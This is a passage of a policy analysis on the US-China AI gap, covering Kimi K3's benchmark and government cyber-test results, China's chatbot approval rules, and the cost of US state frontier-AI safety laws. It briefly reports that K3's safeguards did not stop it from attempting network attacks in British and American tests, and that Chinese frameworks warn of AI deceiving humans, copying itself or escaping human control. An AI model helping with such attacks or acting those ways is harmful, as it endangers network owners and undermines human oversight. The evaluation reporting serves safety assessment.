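Moonshot's Kimi K3 did very well with Arena's voters and much worse on the government's tests. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that when K3 was released on 16 July 2026, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, it tied with Sol and finished ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios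 warned that the model had been available for only a few hours, but its next headline was *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026).

Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that the rankings firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind only Fable 5 and Sol. It also cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", in which he argues that K3 overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead.

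A week after the release, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. It scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the most capable American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times.

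The two institutes called these results preliminary. K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark, and the institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results provide little information about K3's mathematics or general coding, but they are strong evidence against the idea that China had caught up in every area.

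In *On Kimi K3*, the AI blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. He thought its benchmark scores overstated its practical usefulness, partly because they came from runs at maximum effort, and he judged it "somewhat distilled", meaning trained in part on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain the model's weak hacking results. That is plausible, since a distilled model learns mostly what the other model's outputs contain, and American companies try to block requests for help with attacks.

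The gap hardly mattered for many buyers. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The job cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5, but only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, so low prices were not unique to Chinese models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after Kimi K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

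In his post against regulation, Sacks cited the Arena result and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to Axios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that regulation was the reason. Marcus has the stronger argument. No federal approval rule existed in July 2026, and the scheme Trump had created the month before was voluntary, so an approval rule cannot have helped Moonshot catch up. K3 is evidence that the American lead is short, but it doesn't show how much of that lead a rule would use up. Sacks had a stronger case when he warned about what future approval requirements might do.

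AISI treats the gap between closed and downloadable models as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models, before anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills and no effective safeguards. A shorter gap gives defenders less time.

### Estimates up to December 2026

By November the talk of parity had faded. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese model's score was 28% lower, whereas China Daily had reported a gap of 3% a month earlier. Part of the increase comes from a recent change to Artificial Analysis's index, which added some tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware also reported that tighter American rules on renting chips abroad had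 delayed Z.ai's releases, that American companies had made distillation harder, and that the gap might grow to nine months from the six to seven months measured at the time.

*China's AI runs on American chips*, a December article by 80,000 Hours, put the US lead at six and a half months. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months but would add about two more, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. Estimates based on release dates miss this extra lead.

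| Date | Source | What it compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sacks, at a conference | No method given | 3 to 6 months |
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 and the best US model, 19 benchmarks | Over 20% more software and hacking tasks solved |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models each day, one index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking, eight benchmarks | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on long software and hacking tasks |
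| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | Top models' scores | 2.7% |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, one index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Sacks, in Fox Business | No method given | 6 to 9 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Model scores | 6% |
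| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, hacking only | Step 17 against step 28.5 of a 32-step attack |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Dozens of AI tests | 6.5 months |

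Epoch put the US lead over China in spring 2026 at four months, while CAISI put it at eight. The four-month difference between these estimates is longer than the 90-day review window that officials dropped from Trump's voluntary scheme. It may be true that "every month counts," but nobody can measure the lead to the nearest month.

### How fast past leads closed

The longest American lead on record came after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model passed it on Epoch's index until May 2024, 14 months later. Later leads were shorter. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with o1-mini and o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 overtook o1-mini four months later. The full o1 came out in December 2024, and by May 2025 a revised R1 was within a point of it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, stayed ahead for about seven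 and a half months, and GPT-5 for almost eight. GLM-5.2 then matched GPT-5.2 after six months in CAISI's tests.

These intervals are approximate. DeepSeek V3.2 was two points below o3 in Epoch's earlier table and within a point in the later one, which counts as a match, although neither model had changed. Even so, the intervals contradict two popular accounts. China took longer to match GPT-5 than o1, so it was not steadily closing the gap with the United States, and no American company built a lead after GPT-4 that lasted a year.

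Chinese developers catch up through several channels, which ChinaTalk collectively calls "drafting". They read published research and hear about promising techniques from other researchers. They can save compute by using methods that American companies have already shown to work. Some of the specialised training data and practice environments that companies buy are far cheaper a few months after they go on sale. Other channels include theft of secrets or model weights, and access to American chips through smuggling or foreign cloud providers.

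Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the channel that has drawn the most attention. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had conducted about 16 million exchanges with its models to collect training data. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges, also aimed largely at software work. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if its companies gained nothing from following American ones.

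This record makes it doubtful that being first brings a lasting advantage on its own. The United States had the best model in April 2025 and still led a year later, but it had to build several new models to do so, and any company that had stopped would have lost its lead within months. Customers also switch providers. Polsia, a San Francisco startup that runs other companies' workflows with AI agents, moved most of its work to a MiniMax model when its bills rose sharply, cutting its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000, El Financiero reports. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. Some buyers care less about having the best model than about having one that is good enough and cheap. That weakens the claim that a few months' lead in capability locks in the world's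 customers, though it doesn't weaken Sacks's worry that cheap Chinese systems could win them.

### Could a short lead still be decisive?

Defenders of the race can reply that history is a poor guide, because until recently people did nearly all AI research. ChinaTalk notes that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can write code by itself could set off the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If AI made research five times faster, a developer that reached that speed six months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of progress, at the old pace, in those six months.

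The frontier has advanced almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so each month of lead is now a larger gap in capability. A seven-month lead is about eight points on the index at the current 14 points a year, but would be three and a half at the six points a year that Epoch gives for models without reasoning. thezvi made the same point in writing that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

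But the follower's own research would eventually speed up too, still six months behind. To keep its advantage, the leader would need to use those six months to do something the follower could not undo, such as disabling its systems or gaining a decisive military edge. Otherwise, the lead would last only if the follower's AI-driven research moved more slowly, which is possible because American companies have far more compute. The acceleration of 2024 did not shut China out, since DeepSeek had a competitive reasoning model within months. That may be a weak precedent, though, because OpenAI sold access to its reasoning models and others could study what they did. If a company kept its best research model to itself, followers would have much less to learn from.

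The evidence on who is closer to automating research is mixed. ChinaTalk argues that China has gained the most from following the United States in coding agents, and trails least there. But on CAISI's private software test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the American model Mythos Preview scored 80%. If research depends on work that resembles the private test, the American lead in the skill that matters most for a feedback loop could be larger than the overall figures suggest.

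The decisive-lead argument is therefore hard to dismiss, but it supports only some of what opponents of safety rules want. The loop of automated research would run inside the companies, on unreleased models, so delaying public release would not interrupt it unless the rule also restricted internal use. Caps on training compute or limits on automated research would interrupt it directly, so the argument is a much stronger objection to them.

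## What rules does China impose on its own AI developers, and is it racing to superintelligence?

When David Sacks wrote in January 2025 that China would "obviously not" hold back its own AI companies, China had already imposed three sets of binding rules on AI services, and it has added more since. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a government review, which no American law requires. But Chinese officials use the review mainly to keep banned content out of chatbots, and they don't make developers prove that a model could not escape human control or help someone build a weapon. So the claim that China leaves its developers free is false, but it is much closer to the truth if limited to catastrophic risk.

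### The binding rules since 2022

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has led most of this work. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, articles or products a user sees, took effect in March 2022. Operators of services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society must file their algorithms within ten working days after launch, so the filing itself does not delay the launch. The later rules repeat this description of services, which is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide to the filings lists the required documents: a signed commitment, an account of who in the company is responsible for safety, the company's own assessment of the algorithm, and a summary for publication.

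The next rules, in force since January 2023, cover "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Regulators wrote them in response to deepfakes, but they also apply to chatbots. Providers must verify their users' identities and label output that could mislead people. Xie and Zhao (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describe an early effect. On 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, and told their developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

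The rules that matter most to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Interim Measures for generative AI, came two weeks later. AGORA has an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in China. If a service could influence opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing.

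Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible or audible mark and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for these marks and warn users when a post appears to come from AI.

China's Cybersecurity Law first mentioned AI in an amendment that took effect in January 2026. The new article commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It mostly describes what the government will do and adds little to what a developer must do before releasing a model.

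Rules on human-like AI services followed in July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous chat, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Like much American state legislation on chatbots, the rules address harm to individual users.

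China does not have a general AI law. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the State Council had been working on one since mid-2023. Meanwhile, regulators have written separate rules for each use of AI that worried them, which lets them act fast but leaves gaps.

### How a company gets a chatbot approved

A developer begins by testing its own model. The main guide is *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Under this guide, the developer should check samples of its training data and discard any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer then needs to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

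The model must also pass two tests on refusals. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer, which includes questions on China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses every political question.

Jia, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, notes in a brief for a Tsinghua University research centre that the 2024 document containing these numbers was not mandatory, and that its effect depended on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. He still considered it a milestone, because it was the first time a national body had specified what an AI safety assessment should cover. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published a national standard, *Basic Security Requirements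 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which took effect that November. The GB/T prefix in its number marks it as recommended, but companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it, since officials judge applications by similar criteria.

The company next submits its assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC, which passes it to the national office. According to the Guangzhou guide, the national office gives each successful service a number and adds it to a public list that it updates regularly. A business whose product sends requests over the internet to someone else's approved model only has to register. By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services, 238 of them that year, and another 105 products built on approved models had registered.

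Officials review paperwork and also test the models. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC staff were putting batches of questions to them. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the whole process took months.

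The Chinese word for this procedure means "filing", which suggests that a company only notifies the government. Liu (2025) argues that the algorithm filing's legal status is contested, that it is unclear what companies must submit, and that the public learns too little from it. For generative AI, the filing works much like a licence, because a service cannot lawfully open to the public without a filing number. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that contrasts China's licensing of certain AI systems with the United States' tendency to prohibit particular uses.

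China's own rules are a problem for Sacks's warning about an FDA for AI. China already makes developers wait for official clearance, yet its best models have stayed within about four to eight months of the American ones. This does not show that a similar rule wouldn't slow American developers. Chinese companies might have been closer without the reviews, and reviewing a chatbot's answers may be quicker than seriously testing whether a model can design a pathogen. But Sacks's argument is about lost time, and a three-month wait delays a company equally whether it is for a censor or a safety inspector.

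The review applies only when a company opens a service to the Chinese public. The Interim Measures explicitly exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it for its own research without a CAC assessment. If the feedback loop of AI-driven research ever starts in China, it could run for months before this review applied.

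### Content control and catastrophic risk

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as violence, pornography and false information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination and respect intellectual property, and they may not use their algorithms or data to build monopolies. Some of these duties resemble rules in Colorado and the European Union, but the political ones are listed first.

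The same article covers national security in general terms, and a regulator could try to stretch it to cover a model that helps people make weapons, but the more specific documents give little sign of this. The 2024 security requirements do mention long-term dangers. They urge developers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for uses such as writing malicious software or making biological and chemical weapons. They don't set a test or pass mark for any of this, though they do for political answers. The 2025 standard's annex on the main risks covers training data and generated content.

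China's fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025. The committee warned that AI could escape human control, repeating a warning from the first version, published in September 2024. It also discussed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are close to those listed in California's statute, but the framework is voluntary.

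Chinese companies' safety promises are also voluntary. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the company pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, although China did not join the governments' statement there. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be open about what the models can do. These pledges resemble those American companies made in 2023, before any state turned such promises into law.

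Kimi K3 shows a gap in the binding rules described above. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and the rules don't include a hacking test that Moonshot would have had to pass. A Chinese company could satisfy the censors and still publish the weights of a model that helps attackers break into a network.

The table compares the main duties in force in the two countries in late 2026.

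| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does a public chatbot need official clearance? | Yes, if it could influence opinion or mobilise people | No. Federal testing before release is voluntary |
| Must the developer control political content? | Yes, under the Interim Measures | No general duty |
| Must the developer label AI-generated content? | Yes, since September 2025 | No general federal duty |
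| Must the developer publish a plan for catastrophic risk? | No. Framework 2.0 and company pledges are voluntary | Yes in California. No federal duty |
| Do the rules reach models that the public cannot use? | The Interim Measures exempt them | California's cover some, for instance by requiring protection of unreleased weights |

Chinese developers face heavier requirements than American ones before they can launch a service. But US state rules are stricter than China's on the dangers that frontier safety laws address. Opponents of a California-style safety law can therefore truthfully say that China has no binding equivalent, but not that it has chosen to leave its AI companies unregulated.

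Siddiqui and colleagues found more common ground than this comparison suggests. They read 44 policy and company documents from the two countries in the original languages and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's order, which was one of their main American sources. Agreeing that a risk exists also takes less commitment than adopting a rule against it.

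### How lenient is the regime?

The draft of the Interim Measures that the CAC released for comment in April 2023 was much stricter than the final version. It required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that produced banned material so that it would not do so again. The July version required providers to take effective measures to make output more accurate and to correct problems by retraining or other means, without the three-month deadline.

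The change in scope probably mattered more. The final measures left out research and internal use, which the law firm Han Kun (2023) judged had greatly lightened the burden on developers while they were building models. The exclusion also relieved companies that only wanted AI to make their own staff more efficient. Cai (2023), a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun who compared the two versions, described the final duties as more restrained and read them as official encouragement for the industry.

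The CAC issued the draft alone, but it issued the final measures jointly with six other bodies, including the state's economic planners and the ministries for science and for industry. These other agencies have more to gain from a strong AI sector than an internet censor does. Article 3 of the final measures provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision and gives development and security equal weight.

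The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang calls the resulting approach strategically lenient. She argues that Chinese AI laws give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal to the industry that the state wants growth, and to coordinate companies and local governments to that end. She thinks this may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk that regulation lags behind until an accident or disaster. In an earlier article, which Abiri cites, she argued that Beijing had used its crackdown on internet platforms partly to push big technology companies towards core technologies, including AI.

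Of the scholarly views here, Zhang's gives the most support to Sacks's premise. If she is right, the number of Chinese rules doesn't prove that they hold developers back much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the national safety standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. For example, under the standard, developers should keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have explicit permission, but compliance would be very hard to check.

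China does enforce its rules in some areas. The CAC reported that in the first months of a 2025 campaign it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including small apps and agents. The company in Hangzhou lost months to its review. Most likely, Beijing enforces strictly where a chatbot might embarrass the party and loosely elsewhere. Enforcement on catastrophic risk has so far been loose, so a Chinese developer has little to fear from the state if it skips a test for dangerous capabilities.

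Some people in China also argue that rules would make their country lose the race. Abiri finds that officials and companies in both countries use their rival's progress as a reason to keep regulation light. Chinese opponents of a strict AI law can point to American deregulation, just as Sacks points to China. This may partly explain why China lacks binding rules on catastrophic risk, which is itself used as evidence for the argument that safety rules would hand China the lead.

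### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

A government that heavily censors its chatbots could still want to build superintelligence before anyone else. Some of the fear behind the China argument depends on the belief that Beijing is trying to do this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. A government that believed all three would have a strong reason to race, and the dispute over China is largely about whether its leaders do.

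In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race, he writes, "needs at least two competitors trying to win". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that people and organisations tied to the United States created and promoted this story almost entirely by themselves. He adds that many of its most prominent promoters stand to gain from it, through their investments or looser regulation. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

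He does not dismiss superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him at length calling it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. He considers the fiction dangerous because of this possibility. If some officials believe they are competing for permanent dominance and others think AI is an important but ordinary technology, each side will misread the other. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

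In their article, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they even thought it desirable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no major investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. They also cite a 2024 party resolution on reform, which Xi Jinping helped draft and which details the leadership's aims. The resolution concentrates on economic development and overcoming China's technological weak points, and it proposes an oversight system for AI security.

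The Chinese government talks most about putting AI to use. Its "AI+" initiative aims to spread the technology through industry, science, public services and consumer goods. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Like the goals of the 2017 plan, these targets don't mention AI that surpasses humans. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that AI work should be strongly oriented towards applications, and he warned of unprecedented risks.

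ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, was invited to a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 about the government's annual work report. The newsletter concluded that if Liang hoped to win Li over to AGI, he failed, because the report repeated the AI+ initiative and mentioned large models only in connection with their wide application. *China's AI Strategy* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, found the same emphasis. It recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why Xi had not found the American lead intolerable, given what American laboratories claimed AI would do. The panel largely failed to answer, and the simplest explanation is that Xi did not believe the laboratories.

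American Affairs cautions against seeing China's approach as a fallback for a country that can't reach the frontier. Beijing clearly wants to lead the world in AI, but it measures success differently, and Americans seldom judge their own record by China's measures. One of these is the use of AI in machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese robotaxi services spreading to cities around the world and companies rushing to build humanoid robots by the thousand. A Chinese official could think China is winning while an American official, looking at test scores, thinks it is behind.

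### The contrary evidence

In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks, and a month later Beijing's city government adopted measures to promote it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the Politburo may have had ChatGPT in mind rather than a machine that outperforms humans at everything. As early as 2018 Xi told the Politburo that faster progress in AI was a strategic way to win the initiative in global technological competition. He was describing a contest over technology, but not a race to superintelligence.

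CSET makes the strongest case that the state wants AGI. It was responding to articles in which Eric Schmidt, former chair of the National Security Commission on AI, and the retired general Jack Shanahan praised China for applying AI across society while American companies fixated on AGI. CSET agreed with them about American companies but argued that China, besides spreading AI through its economy, also funds several routes to AGI. These include large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect computers to human brains, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. According to CSET, many of China's top AI scientists believe the embodied route is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI.

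If CSET is right, the popular contrast between a China focused on applications and an America focused on AGI is misleading, because a fleet of robots or self-driving cars is a product that also gives AI systems experience to learn from. China's emphasis on applications is then weaker evidence of indifference to AGI than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke take it to be. But CSET shows only that China is pursuing AGI, not that it is hurrying to get there first. A country that expected a decisive advantage within a few years would probably concentrate its chips on the fastest route. Spreading money across several slower routes looks more like ordinary long-term science policy.

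Company leaders are much less guarded than officials. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's destination was AGI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they acknowledge an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about it.

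These statements are hard to square with a strict reading of *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, since at least two major Chinese companies say they share OpenAI's goal. Company leaders in both China and California have reasons to exaggerate, because a grand goal attracts investors and talented staff. It is also unclear whether the aims of the state and the companies can stay separate for long. Amadori and colleagues also cite a 1 trillion yuan funding commitment from the state-owned Bank of China for AI and robotics, and reports that officials had warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States, for fear they might give away secrets or be detained.

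Outsiders can't observe the Politburo's deliberations, so the absence of a visible crash programme to build superintelligence proves little by itself. The original Manhattan Project was secret too, though a modern equivalent would be harder to hide because it would need enormous quantities of chips and electricity. Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to copy, and it would be strange for the government to allow this if it thought the next model might decide the balance of power.

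Several of the doubts about a Chinese race come from one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote the article in The Wire China. Rendall and colleagues quote him, although they cite other analysts as well. Much of the evidence dates from 2025, before Kimi K3. It suggests that through 2025 China's leaders wanted to lead in AI and funded research on AGI, but gave no clear public sign that they expected superintelligence soon or were rushing to reach it before the Americans. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if China's leaders come to believe the American story of a race, because they may then feel they have to join in.

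## How much would safety rules slow American developers?

Sacks's warning that "every month counts" applies only to rules that would delay American developers by months. State laws passed so far require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits. Published estimates put the cost of meeting such requirements at about 1% or less of the cost of a frontier training run. Compulsory approval before release could cause much longer delays, but no American law requires it, so the best evidence about delay comes from 2026, when the government and developers held models back.

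### What the laws require

Three states have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models: California with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. All three cover developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of such companies at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

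California's law requires little that these companies weren't already doing. Besides the safety plan, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. A system card, the safety document that large developers usually publish with a model anyway, meets this requirement. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made those summaries confidential. Anthropic supported the bill.

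New York's final version, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, its requirements for safety plans and transparency reports are identical to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the duties could grow. Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers from 2027 to file an ownership statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

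The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety plan, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a harder test than the one in Illinois, where auditors check only whether a company follows its own plan. The verifier could not block a release. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would have 72 hours to refer any imminent danger it found to the commerce secretary.

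| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the largest developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, $1 million a day for each violation of the transparency and audit duties |
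| Must a model wait for official clearance? | No | No | No | No, but the commerce secretary could suspend it in an emergency |

### What compliance costs

Few opponents of these laws have estimated the burden, but Rinehart (2025) did in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several leading language models to read the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply. That version included outside audits, which the final law does not. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart took the first-year figure to mean roughly one full-time employee, and he thought the wide range showed how unpredictable the law would be.

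If the highest figure of 2,810 hours is right and every hour costs $500, closer to an outside lawyer's fee than an employee's wage, compliance would cost about $1.4 million in the first year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates that put individual training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For a programme at the low end, $200 million, the first year of compliance would cost 0.7% as much as the programme itself.

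Rinehart's figure could be too low. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* applied the same method to a California regulation on risk assessments. Estimates from two language models ranged from 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, while officials had projected 120. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and AEI calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". But even if the real burden were five times Rinehart's highest figure, it would be about $7 million, or 3.5% of the cost of the same training programme.

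The Future Society, a group that favours regulation, reached a similar sum by another method. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the European Union's AI law then under discussion. The estimate included San Francisco salaries for a team of five, fees for outside testers and the cost of documentation. It came to about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07% of an investment of nearly €2 billion. This percentage is much smaller than 0.7% mainly because the analysis counted the full price of buying the chips, while estimates of training cost usually spread that price over the chips' working life. The share rose to 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is a good reason to exempt smaller developers.

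A critic and a supporter of regulation both put the cost at around a million dollars, though neither measured what a company had spent. A commentary published by the New York State Senate, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, calls the cost trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which is true if these figures are right.

The expense of testing doesn't determine how long it would delay a release. The Future Society assumed that a team of five would need more than five months of extra testing for a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the team could start only after training ended, and the company had to wait for the results before releasing the model, those five months would use up most or all of an American lead of four to eight months. If the team tested early versions during training, the delay could be close to zero. The state laws let the developer choose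 the tests and when to run them. Sacks has reason to fear a future rule that required months of testing on the finished model, because the delay would hurt American developers far more than the expense.

### How many state laws reach frontier developers?

Opponents of state regulation also argue that complying with many different laws is slower than complying with one. In January 2026 a coalition told Congress in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that "growing regulatory fragmentation" threatened national security. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and by July 2026 Slaughter and May had counted more than 1,800 across 46 states.

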